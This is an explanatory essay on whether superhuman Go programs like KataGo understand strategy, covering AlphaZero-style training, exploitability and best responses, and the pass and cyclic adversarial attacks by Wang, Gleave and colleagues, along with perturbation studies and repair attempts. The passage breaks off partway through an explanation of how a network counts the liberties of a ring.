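# Do superhuman game-playing agents understand strategy? What their defeats by weak opponents show

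## Self-play agents, best responses and the question their defeats raise

A self-play agent is a program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself, often starting with only the rules. Such programs now play Go, chess and several other games better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any professional. Yet human amateurs, even novices, beat the program they trained. People disagree about why KataGo loses to it. Some conclude that KataGo never understood Go, while others think it plays Go very well and has a few gaps.

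"Superhuman" here means stronger than the best human players in ordinary games, not perfect. The gap to humans is still real, and it is recent. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in a three-game match with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points. He wanted the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin lost the first game and won the other two. Even then, he would not say that he could consistently beat KataGo with two extra stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

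### How an AlphaZero-style agent works

KataGo follows the training method DeepMind published for AlphaZero, a single algorithm that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero was given the rules of each game but no human games to study. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a champion program built on decades of human expertise, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

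The agent combines a neural network with a search. The network is a function with millions of adjustable parameters, written θ, that takes a board position *s* and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The network's policy head outputs **p**, a probability for each possible move, which serves as a guess about which moves are worth considering. The value head outputs *v*, an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

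KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional when it simply plays the move that its policy head rates highest. Normally, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search before choosing a move, building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the result is added to the running average of every position on the path to it.

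The choice of path matters most. At a position *x* where it is the program's turn, the search follows the move to the next position *c* that has the highest score:

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \, p(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here V̄(*c*) is the average value of the positions examined so far at and below *c*, *p*(*c*) is the policy head's probability for the move, *S* counts the positions in the tree at and below a given point, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the policy head gives a high probability but the search has hardly tried. At the opponent's turns the signs flip, and the search follows the move that looks worst for the program. Once the search has used up its budget of positions, or "visits", the program picks its move according to the visit counts, which in serious play usually means the move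 with the most visits.

The network's estimates therefore influence which moves the search examines. Suppose that α is 1 and that one move has a probability of 0.9 and an average value of 0.2. A better move has a probability of only 0.001 and, because the search has not tried it yet, a provisional value of 0.1. Under the formula, the search first tries the better move after roughly 12,000 visits. A program limited to a few thousand visits would never try it. This selectiveness also makes the search efficient. AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

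KataGo gets stronger with more visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. They put KataGo at about 2,738 with no search, about 3,063 with 8 visits a move and about 4,500 with 512. The best human was rated 3,845 at the time, and KataGo passed that level at around 128 visits. *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, in Korea JoongAng Daily, reports that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations within a 20-second limit in the 2026 match. The Elo estimates assume that strength is transitive, so that a player who beats B will also beat anyone B beats. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and their own adversary is an exception to it.

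Training starts with random parameters. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search before every move. For each position it stores the search's move probabilities, π, and once the game is over it adds the final result, *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1 from the point of view of the player to move. It then adjusts θ to make the following quantity smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

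The first term penalises the value head for predicting the wrong result. The second penalises the policy head for departing from the probabilities the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The updated network then plays the next batch of games.

This loop can improve its own play because the search usually finds slightly better moves than the policy head does alone. Once the policy head has learned to imitate the search, the next search starts from better guesses. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a queue of training data in which new games of slightly better quality keep replacing old ones. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the search improves the policy only while its value estimates are accurate enough. If the value head misjudges some kind of position, the search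 can favour the wrong moves, and the policy head will then learn to copy them.

Game results correct such an error, but they are scarce. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that the policy head's target is ready as soon as a search finishes, whereas the value head's target arrives only at the end of the game. A game of 250 moves yields 250 search results but only one outcome, shared by all 250 positions. The outcome also corrects the value head only for positions that come up in self-play. Developers add random noise to the search during training to widen the range of games, but two copies of the same program will still seldom reach a kind of position that neither favours.

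Self-play can still discover a great deal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero's predecessors, gives an example. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found the corner openings that human players had refined over many centuries. It later dropped some of them for openings of its own, which professionals now study. Wang and colleagues say that self-play also tends to find the easy exploits, which training then removes. The weaknesses that remain should therefore be hard to find by chance.

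### Values, equilibria and best responses

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Go and chess fit this description if a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A policy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, in every position.

Suppose that the first player has to reveal a policy in advance, and the second player then picks the most damaging reply. The first player should choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. In a finite zero-sum game the average payoff that this secures is exactly the payoff to which the second player can hold the first by the same kind of caution. Game theorists call this number the minimax value of the game:

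$$v^* = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

where *u* is the first player's average payoff. For chess, most experts believe that the value is 0, a draw. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a zero-sum game a player who follows an equilibrium policy gets at least the minimax value on average, whatever the opponent does.

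A best response is a policy that does as well as any policy can against one particular opponent whose policy stays fixed. A policy's exploitability is the amount by which a best response's winnings against it exceed the minimax value. A policy with zero exploitability has no weakness that an opponent could use. When the two sides of a game differ, as Black and White do in Go, researchers usually average over both.

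Rock-paper-scissors makes a convenient example. A win pays +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The equilibrium policy is to play each option a third of the time, and the minimax value is 0. Now take a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The possible replies earn the following:

| Reply | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
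| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

"Always paper" is the best response. No mixture of the three replies can do better, because its payoff is an average of the numbers in the last column. The rock-heavy player loses 0.25 a game to "always paper". The value of the game is 0, so that player's exploitability is 0.25.

"Always paper" is a terrible policy. Anyone who notices it can play scissors every time and win every game, so its exploitability is 1, four times that of the rock-heavy player it beats. The rock-heavy player beats "always scissors" by 0.25 a game, so the three policies form a cycle: paper beats the rock-heavy mixture, the mixture beats scissors, and scissors beats paper. The results in Go form a similar cycle, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the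 adversary. A best response only has to be good against one opponent, so a weak player can beat a strong one without contradiction.

An equilibrium player, by contrast, mixes the three options evenly. This player never loses on average, but only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) use this example to explain why head-to-head results can mislead. They also pitted a near-equilibrium policy against a poorly trained agent in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game popular in research. The near-equilibrium policy won, but it took only about 30% of what a best response could have taken, so the match alone would have made the loser look much less exploitable than it was.

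Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which gave some reason to hope that self-play would lead to an unexploitable policy. In these versions, each player responds to the whole history of the opponent's past play. Responding only to the opponent's latest policy can fail even in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that starts with rock switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, without end. AlphaZero generates its games with the latest version of its network and discards older games as it goes, so the proof does not cover it. Many researchers still expected the problem to fade as players became more skilled. Wojciech Czarnecki and co-authors argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as the players get stronger, but Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against relying on that.

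### Why a trained adversary gives only a lower bound

In principle, a policy's exploitability is simple to compute. Holding the victim's policy fixed turns the game into a single-player problem, which a computer can solve by working backwards from the final positions. It takes the value of the best continuation when the responder is to move, and the average value of the continuations, weighted by the victim's move probabilities, when the victim is to move. The value it calculates for the opening position is the best response's payoff.

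The calculation does not require knowing the value of the game. Timbers and colleagues show that the two players' minimax values cancel out when the results for both sides are added, because one value is the negative of the other. Go's size is therefore the obstacle, rather than the mere fact that nobody has solved it, because the procedure has to cover every position that the responder could bring about. An exact calculation is just barely feasible for two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a poker game with fixed bet sizes and about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. A victim that always plays the same move in the same position would shrink the task, but the responder alone can still choose among hundreds of moves at a time in a game that may last well over 200 moves.

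Researchers therefore train an opponent. They freeze the victim and have a second agent, the adversary, play many games against it, learning from the results by much the same method that produced the victim. A true best response would do at least as well as the adversary, so the adversary's average payoff is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If an adversary played half its games with each colour and won 97% of them overall, its average payoff would be 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, and the victim's exploitability would be at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

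A trained opponent may win much less than a best response would. Timbers and colleagues checked their method on poker policies simple enough for the best response to be calculated exactly. Against a policy that always calls, their trained opponent won 1.61 big blinds a game (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet), summed over both seats, while a best response wins 2.33. In chess, they trained their own version of AlphaZero and tried to exploit copies saved during training. The method beat the copy saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against all those saved at 100,000 or later, although even the finished agent could not beat Stockfish above that program's fifth difficulty level. They suspected that the adversary failed because it started from random play, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. A winning adversary proves that an agent has a weakness, but the agent may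 still have one if the adversary loses, because the search may have been poor.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is clearly better at chess. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit. Wang and colleagues likewise track their adversary's training time and the computation it uses during play. They also require non-transitivity, so that an adversary that is simply better at Go does not count as an attack. Choosing a notion of best response that suits a learned policy is harder than these definitions suggest.

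### Two views of what the defeats mean

Everyone in this debate can accept that KataGo is imperfect. Wang and colleagues assumed it had weak spots, because optimal play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. The disagreement is about what kind of weak spots they are, and it leads people to expect different experimental results on how many kinds of failure there are, how broadly a repair works and what the network contains. An answer on one point doesn't settle the others, since a network could contain the right concepts and still be very hard to repair.

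The no-understanding view holds that the agents' skill is pattern matching that resembles strategy but lacks its concepts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends a version of this view in *David beats Go-liath*, where he doubts that AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" and suspects that it relied partly on "massive data without true depth". If the view is right, agents should fail in many different ways wherever play moves away from the training games. Adding positions to the training data should help with those positions and little else. A search inside the network should find surface regularities where a human player has concepts, such as the safety of a group of stones from capture.

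According to the blind-spot view, the agents are competent strategic players that fail in a few narrow kinds of position. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases, and Wang and colleagues write of "blind spots" in the programs they beat. If this view is right, failures should be few and similar, and training on the missing kind of position should also protect against variations not included in the training. The network should contain the relevant concepts and use them correctly in ordinary positions, and there should be an identifiable fault where play breaks down.

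## How weak opponents beat the Go program KataGo

The attacks on KataGo depend on how stones are captured in Go. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes its stones off the board. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because a stone played into either eye would have no liberties, and the opponent can't fill both at once. A group is alive if it has two eyes or can certainly make them when it needs them. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead. Players usually leave dead stones where they are and agree to remove them when the game ends.

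### A forerunner in simulated robotics

The method behind the attacks comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which attacked agents much weaker than KataGo that controlled human-shaped robots in a physics simulator. These agents had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps but were still well below human level at the sports they played.

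In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. The researchers then stopped training the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. This blocker won 86% of its games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

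To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a fixed one, typical of the start of a game. Blinding raised the ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but the blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it.

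Opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of games against the same runner, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough. The adversary's behaviour also had to suit the rules of the game. In sumo wrestling, a player who falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the kneeling adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

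The runner played well only when its opponent behaved roughly as opponents had in training, and this is the kind of failure that the no-understanding view predicts. But few people would have thought these robots understood their sport in the first place. They also reacted without looking ahead, whereas KataGo can examine the consequences of a move before playing it.

### How the attack on KataGo works

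Wang and colleagues froze a copy of the strongest KataGo network available at the time of their main experiments. Their adversary could submit any position to this network and read its outputs, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but it had no access to the network's parameters. The adversary's own network was small and needed about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's needs to evaluate a position. It trained on games against the frozen KataGo but learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

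The main change is in the search. An ordinary tree search expects the opponent to find the reply that looks worst for the searcher, so it sees no value in a trap that a good reply would refute. When it is KataGo's turn, the adversary's search asks KataGo's policy head for its move probabilities instead, and draws a reply at random from them:

$$c \sim \pi^{v}(x)$$

Here *x* is a position with KataGo to move, π<sup>v</sup> is the output of the frozen policy head, and *c* is the position after the reply. On its own turns, the adversary uses essentially the same formula as KataGo to choose which moves to explore.

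Suppose a trap wins the game unless KataGo answers at one particular point, to which its policy head gives a probability of 2%. An ordinary search that found this refutation would value the trap at about −1, a loss. The adversary's search weights KataGo's replies by their probabilities, so it values the trap at about 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96, and the adversary sets the trap.

This search assumes that KataGo plays straight from its policy head, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. It predicts the replies much better but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they used the first version for training and most matches.

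Like Timbers and colleagues in their chess attacks, Wang and colleagues needed a way for an adversary that starts as a beginner to learn from constant losses. KataGo's training code, which they reused, helped somewhat because it also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end, so the network learns something even from a lost game. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum in which the adversary began against an earlier, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning more than half its games. For the more ambitious of their two attacks, they then kept the strongest network as the opponent and raised its search in stages, from one visit to 131,072. Nearly all of these stages required a 75% win rate before the adversary moved on.

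### The pass attack and the dispute over scoring

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Without playing well, it took one corner of the board, let KataGo surround the rest, and scattered stones through KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo then passed, giving up its turn. The adversary passed too, and two passes in a row end the game.

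The adversary won because of the scoring rules. The matches used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal scoring system for computer Go that generally treats stones left on the board as alive. An empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it, so the adversary's stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's own corner counted in full. Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won by a wide margin.

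Many Go players objected to the result for this reason. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters argued that KataGo was right to pass and that the researchers had judged it by rules it wasn't trained on. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and co-author of the final paper, raised a similar doubt on Reddit, asking whether KataGo had ever needed to capture dead stones during its training.

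KataGo's training rules remove some dead stones automatically, but only inside "pass-alive" territory, which is surrounded by groups that the opponent couldn't capture even with any number of moves in a row. Adam Gleave replied to Pelrine that KataGo's territory in these games did not meet this condition, and that he and his colleagues had not changed the scoring rules in KataGo's own code. One of the LessWrong critics looked up the definition and withdrew the objection. Wang and colleagues add that KataGo's network receives the current rules as an input, and that it trained on this version of the rules at least as often as on any other. They also say they turned off the optional features that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents.

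KataGo's network misjudged these positions. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one pass away from losing by about 86. The adversary's network, which had trained on such positions, predicted a 98.6% chance of winning when the true rate was 98.8%. A neural network can therefore evaluate these positions correctly if its training includes them.

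A better objection is that hardly anyone uses KataGo without search. According to the LessWrong discussion, KataGo's creator, David Wu, reproduced the fatal pass with the network alone but found that even a tiny amount of search prevented it. An early version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, had reported that the adversary won more than half its games against a KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman. Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches. At 8 visits a move, the adversary won 15% of its games, or 88% when it simulated KataGo's search in full. At 32 visits or more, it could no longer exploit KataGo. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also puts the attack's limit at around 8 visits.

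The pass attack exposes a fault in KataGo's policy network, but it reveals little about KataGo at full strength. KataGo avoids the pass once it looks a few moves ahead, so the program as a whole can work out the consequence of passing, though one could argue that a player who understood scoring would already know not to pass in these positions. The researchers also patched the fault with one hand-written rule, which forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 of its test games against the patched version. The rule doesn't change the network, so its success doesn't show that the network was close to judging the positions correctly.

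### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program. With the passing trick unavailable, the new adversary learned to make KataGo build a group that closes into a large ring, known as a cyclic group, and then to capture the whole ring. Unlike the pass attack, this one works against KataGo at settings where no human could compete with it. The adversary used 600 visits a move in all the following matches:

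| KataGo's search | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The unpatched results rule out the possibility that the adversary was exploiting a side effect of the patch. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour for each move on a high-end home computer, and it examines over 16,000 times as many positions as the adversary. The 72% figure is less precise than the others because it comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 84%. Even the low end would be remarkable for an opponent that plays ordinary Go badly.

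Training this adversary took much more computation, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo, or roughly six years on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Most of this went into running KataGo's own search, since the adversary needed less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The amount of computation needed gives some support to the blind-spot view, because it suggests that the weakness is hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to study, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

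More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. Pelrine selected ten lost games in which KataGo had used 1,600 visits a move, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. When the researchers gave KataGo 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. They also examined five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits. Even with a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

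The adversary seems to have adapted to deeper searches during its training. In its wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 8.4 moves at ten million visits. A few extra moves make a large difference because each one multiplies the number of possible continuations. KataGo's search also relies on its network to evaluate positions, so if the network evaluates the ring incorrectly, the search may not reveal the problem until it gets very close to the capture.

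The adversary used a different attack before the cyclic one. Pelrine studied games from different stages of its training and found no consistent strategy at the beginning. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly beating KataGo's network without search by luring it into building a huge group with few liberties. The adversary left many of its own stones open to capture around this group, and KataGo failed to detect that the group was running out of liberties. Most of these groups were not rings. This method almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and the adversary gradually replaced it with the cyclic attack.

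The number of blind spots found in KataGo therefore depends on whether it searches. The network alone failed in at least three ways: it passed too early, miscounted the liberties of huge groups and misjudged rings. That is more variety than the blind-spot view would suggest. When KataGo searched thousands of positions a move, only the rings remained a reliable weakness, which fits that view much better. But these experiments weren't designed to count weaknesses. Each training run tends to settle on whatever wins, and once an adversary wins almost every game, training puts little pressure on it to find other weaknesses.

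A very weak early version of KataGo was harder to beat this way than the latest and strongest one. As the adversary improved against the latest version, it began to lose more often to the early one. Pelrine's explanation is that the early version plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, much as human beginners do, and some of these happen to save the group under attack. The stronger version has learned not to waste moves on groups it judges safe, which is normally a strength but can lose it a group when that judgment is wrong.

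### A game against the cyclic adversary

*Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game that shows how the attack unfolds. KataGo played Black with the patch and 1,600 visits a move, against an earlier version of the cyclic adversary. White opened poorly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. Pelrine, who analysed the game, agreed that a strong human playing Black would have had a large advantage.

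At move 20, the adversary started to build a small group in one quarter of the board. Any player would normally consider this group dead. The adversary played most of its other stones close to the edges, which left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helped later. KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could ignore several of the adversary's moves there.

From move 74, the adversary used its "dead" stones as the core of an encirclement. KataGo's stones surrounded the small group and linked up to form a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary surrounded the ring from the outside. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. According to Pelrine, the saving moves would have been trivial for a human of KataGo's usual strength, and even someone who had played for only a few months might have found them. After the adversary's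 move 189, KataGo could no longer save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

In a typical loss, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth first. In another game on the website, played with 4,096 visits, it was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and dropped for the last time at move 272, a move before the adversary captured the ring. The swings may be partly due to a fight over a ko, a position in which the players could recapture single stones forever if the rules didn't forbid it. Still, Wang and colleagues found that the adversary's estimates changed much more slowly.

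These games are probably the best evidence for the no-understanding view. Go players learn early to check whether a group can be captured, and KataGo was confidently wrong about a group that covered much of the board. It stayed wrong for dozens of moves, while the threat was in plain sight. But KataGo had outplayed its opponent everywhere else, and it could hardly have become superhuman with no grasp of capture, because strong play in Go requires constantly judging whether groups are safe. Defenders of the blind-spot view can say that KataGo judges groups well in general and goes wrong when they form a ring, which rarely happens in normal games.

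Even the games that KataGo won don't show that it noticed the threat. Pelrine looked at ten of them, and in all ten the adversary had created a ring or something very close to one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but made a mistake, in some cases because its search didn't predict that KataGo would defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. Its moves might have been a response to the danger, but players also make moves like these to finish a game they have already won.

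KataGo's developers have since added cyclic positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) could still use new cyclic attacks to beat the retrained versions they tested.

### Other programs and human players

The attack sometimes works against other programs too, which suggests that the weakness is not an accident of one particular network. Wang and colleagues tested their adversary, without further training, against two other open-source Go programs that they consider superhuman at the settings they used. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at some disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies and the other programs often played different moves.

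Human players can adjust to their opponent, and they did much better. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without help from a computer. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking, so he would ordinarily have no chance against these programs. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move. Against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games. *Human games*, another page of the project's website, notes that he also captured a cyclic group in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

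Pelrine follows the same plan as the adversary. He sets up a small group for the program to surround, surrounds the resulting ring in turn, and secures the capture before the program defends. Meanwhile he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He also beat the KGS program after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. A human professional who started with nine extra stones would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

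These wins show that the weakness is general enough for a person to learn and describe, not just a particular sequence of moves that happens to confuse one network. But they don't settle how it compares with human weaknesses. A commenter in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objected that people are only carrying out a strategy that a program found with a great deal of computation. In another discussion, *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a commenter pointed out that human experts who lost to a new trick would remember it or hear about it, whereas a program that has finished training will keep losing to it. No one has tested a professional the same way, by training an opponent on a million games against a player who can't learn between games. Even so, the objections don't explain why KataGo misses a danger that Pelrine thinks a novice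 could spot without having seen the trick before.

The adversaries are weak players. Tony Wang, one of the paper's authors and a novice at Go, played two games against the cyclic adversary and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. Over more than 2,300 games, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's level. In all these games the adversaries predicted their opponents' moves as if they were playing KataGo, so they might do somewhat better with an accurate model of human players. The researchers doubt that such a model would help much, because their adversaries often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

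The adversary is a weak player, so its success can't have the simplest explanation, that it found a better way to play Go. Its weakness alone doesn't show that KataGo lacks understanding. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from CHAI, a research group involved in the work, reaches much the same conclusion as David Wu about average and worst cases. That conclusion leaves open what KataGo has learned in the common case.

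### Positions with added stones

An adversary can only reveal weaknesses in positions that it reaches in play. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead took positions from recorded games, added one or two pointless stones, and checked whether a program that had handled the original position correctly now made an obvious mistake.

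The researchers used KataGo with 800 visits as a judge of which added stones were pointless. They accepted a stone only if it changed the judge's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points, and they placed the stones inside territory that already belonged to one of the players. The attack succeeded if the program then chose a move that the judge considered wrong by at least 50 percentage points, or if the program's own estimate of its winning chances was off by at least that much.

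The researchers took 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself and could make KataGo's network choose a bad move in every one. When KataGo also searched ahead, with 50 visits a move, it still chose a bad move in 13 of the games and badly misjudged the winning chances in 11. In one position, Black could kill a large group of white stones. After the researchers added two irrelevant stones, KataGo, playing Black, saved four of its own stones instead, a much smaller gain.

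These figures may exaggerate the programs' weakness, because a game counted as a successful attack if a single altered position fooled the program, and the researchers had about 600,000 altered positions to choose from in an average game. Three amateur players also checked 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of them. The amateurs recognised all the bad moves by networks without search as mistakes, but only 70% of the bad moves by programs with search.

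Lan and colleagues noticed that the network relied too much on which move came last. In the example above, KataGo's network found the right move without any search if its input listed a different move as the most recent. When the researchers averaged the network's answers over two different orders of the same moves, the success rate fell from 84% to 58% for attacks that added one stone, and from 100% to 89% for attacks that could add two. The order of past moves almost never affects what a player should do next, but in normal games good moves often answer the last one, so a network can do well by relying on it. If the no-understanding view is right, we should expect networks to rely on surface regularities like this one.

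Wang and colleagues consider the test unrealistic. The network receives the recent moves as part of its input, and in the altered positions these moves suggest that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move. An opponent can't force KataGo to play such a move. If it could, it would have easier ways to win, such as making KataGo resign.

This is a good reason not to treat the altered positions as a practical attack, but a weaker objection to using them to test understanding. Lan and colleagues point out that a human can take over a game from any legal position, and a player who understands the board shouldn't be misled by two useless stones, whoever put them there. The low number of visits is a bigger limitation. The attack produced bad moves in all 19 games at 25 visits, but it was already becoming less effective at 50, which is fewer than Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to be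 superhuman. The results are therefore better evidence about the network than about KataGo at superhuman strength.

Lan and colleagues argued that the adversary trained by Wang and colleagues would lose to KataGo under realistic scoring, and that steering a strong program into positions it misjudges was still an open problem. This criticism applies to the pass attack but not to the cyclic adversary, which wins by capturing stones in positions that KataGo helped to create.

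KataGo also fails in a position that would hardly occur in a real game. Michael Dennis, a co-author of both adversarial-policy papers, devised the position, which helped to inspire the attack on KataGo. Black has several separate groups and can win by following a simple rule. Whenever White plays between two of the groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any two that are still separate. Once all the groups are connected, Black can capture a large white group. Yet when KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because Black must follow the rule without error over a long series of moves. If so, this weakness has little to do with rings, and KataGo has weaknesses that opponents have not yet learned to exploit.

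## Attempts to repair and explain the weakness in Go programs

Trying to correct KataGo's weakness through training can show what it failed to learn. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer posted on LessWrong in 2023, describes two possible outcomes. KataGo may almost have the right concepts, with "one or two bugs" that further training could remove, which would fit the blind-spot view. Or it may have a "huge field of miscalibrations", so that someone can always train a new adversary however many faults the developers fix, which would fit the no-understanding view. David Wu has since retrained KataGo on rings, and other researchers have tried two further repairs. Wu has also proposed a cause, which the repairs help to test.

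### Counting liberties around a ring

The KataGo networks in these attacks are convolutional. Each layer of a convolutional network calculates new numbers for every point on the board from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it, so information travels only one point per layer. To count a large group's liberties, the network must relay partial counts from stone to stone over dozens of layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

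In his comments on the explainer, Wu suggests how a network might do this. Each stone adds its own liberties to the count that arrives from one side and passes the total on to the other side. If a stone's eastern neighbour reports three liberties and the stone has one of its own, it reports four to the west. In symbols, the message from stone *i* to its neighbour *j* is

$$m_{i \to j}^{(t+1)} = e_i + \sum_{k \in N(i) \setminus \{j\}} m_{k \to i}^{(t)}$$

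Here *t* is the number of layers so far, *e<sub>i</sub>* is the number of empty points next to stone *i*, and *N*(*i*) is the set of stones connected directly to it. The sum leaves out *j* so that a count never goes straight back to where it came from. The estimate at any stone is its own liberties plus all the messages that reach it. (Wu also mentions a correction for empty points that touch the group in several places, which the example below avoids.)

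This method gives the right answer for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, because only one path connects any two stones. A ring has two paths between any two stones, and a message can go all the way round and start again.

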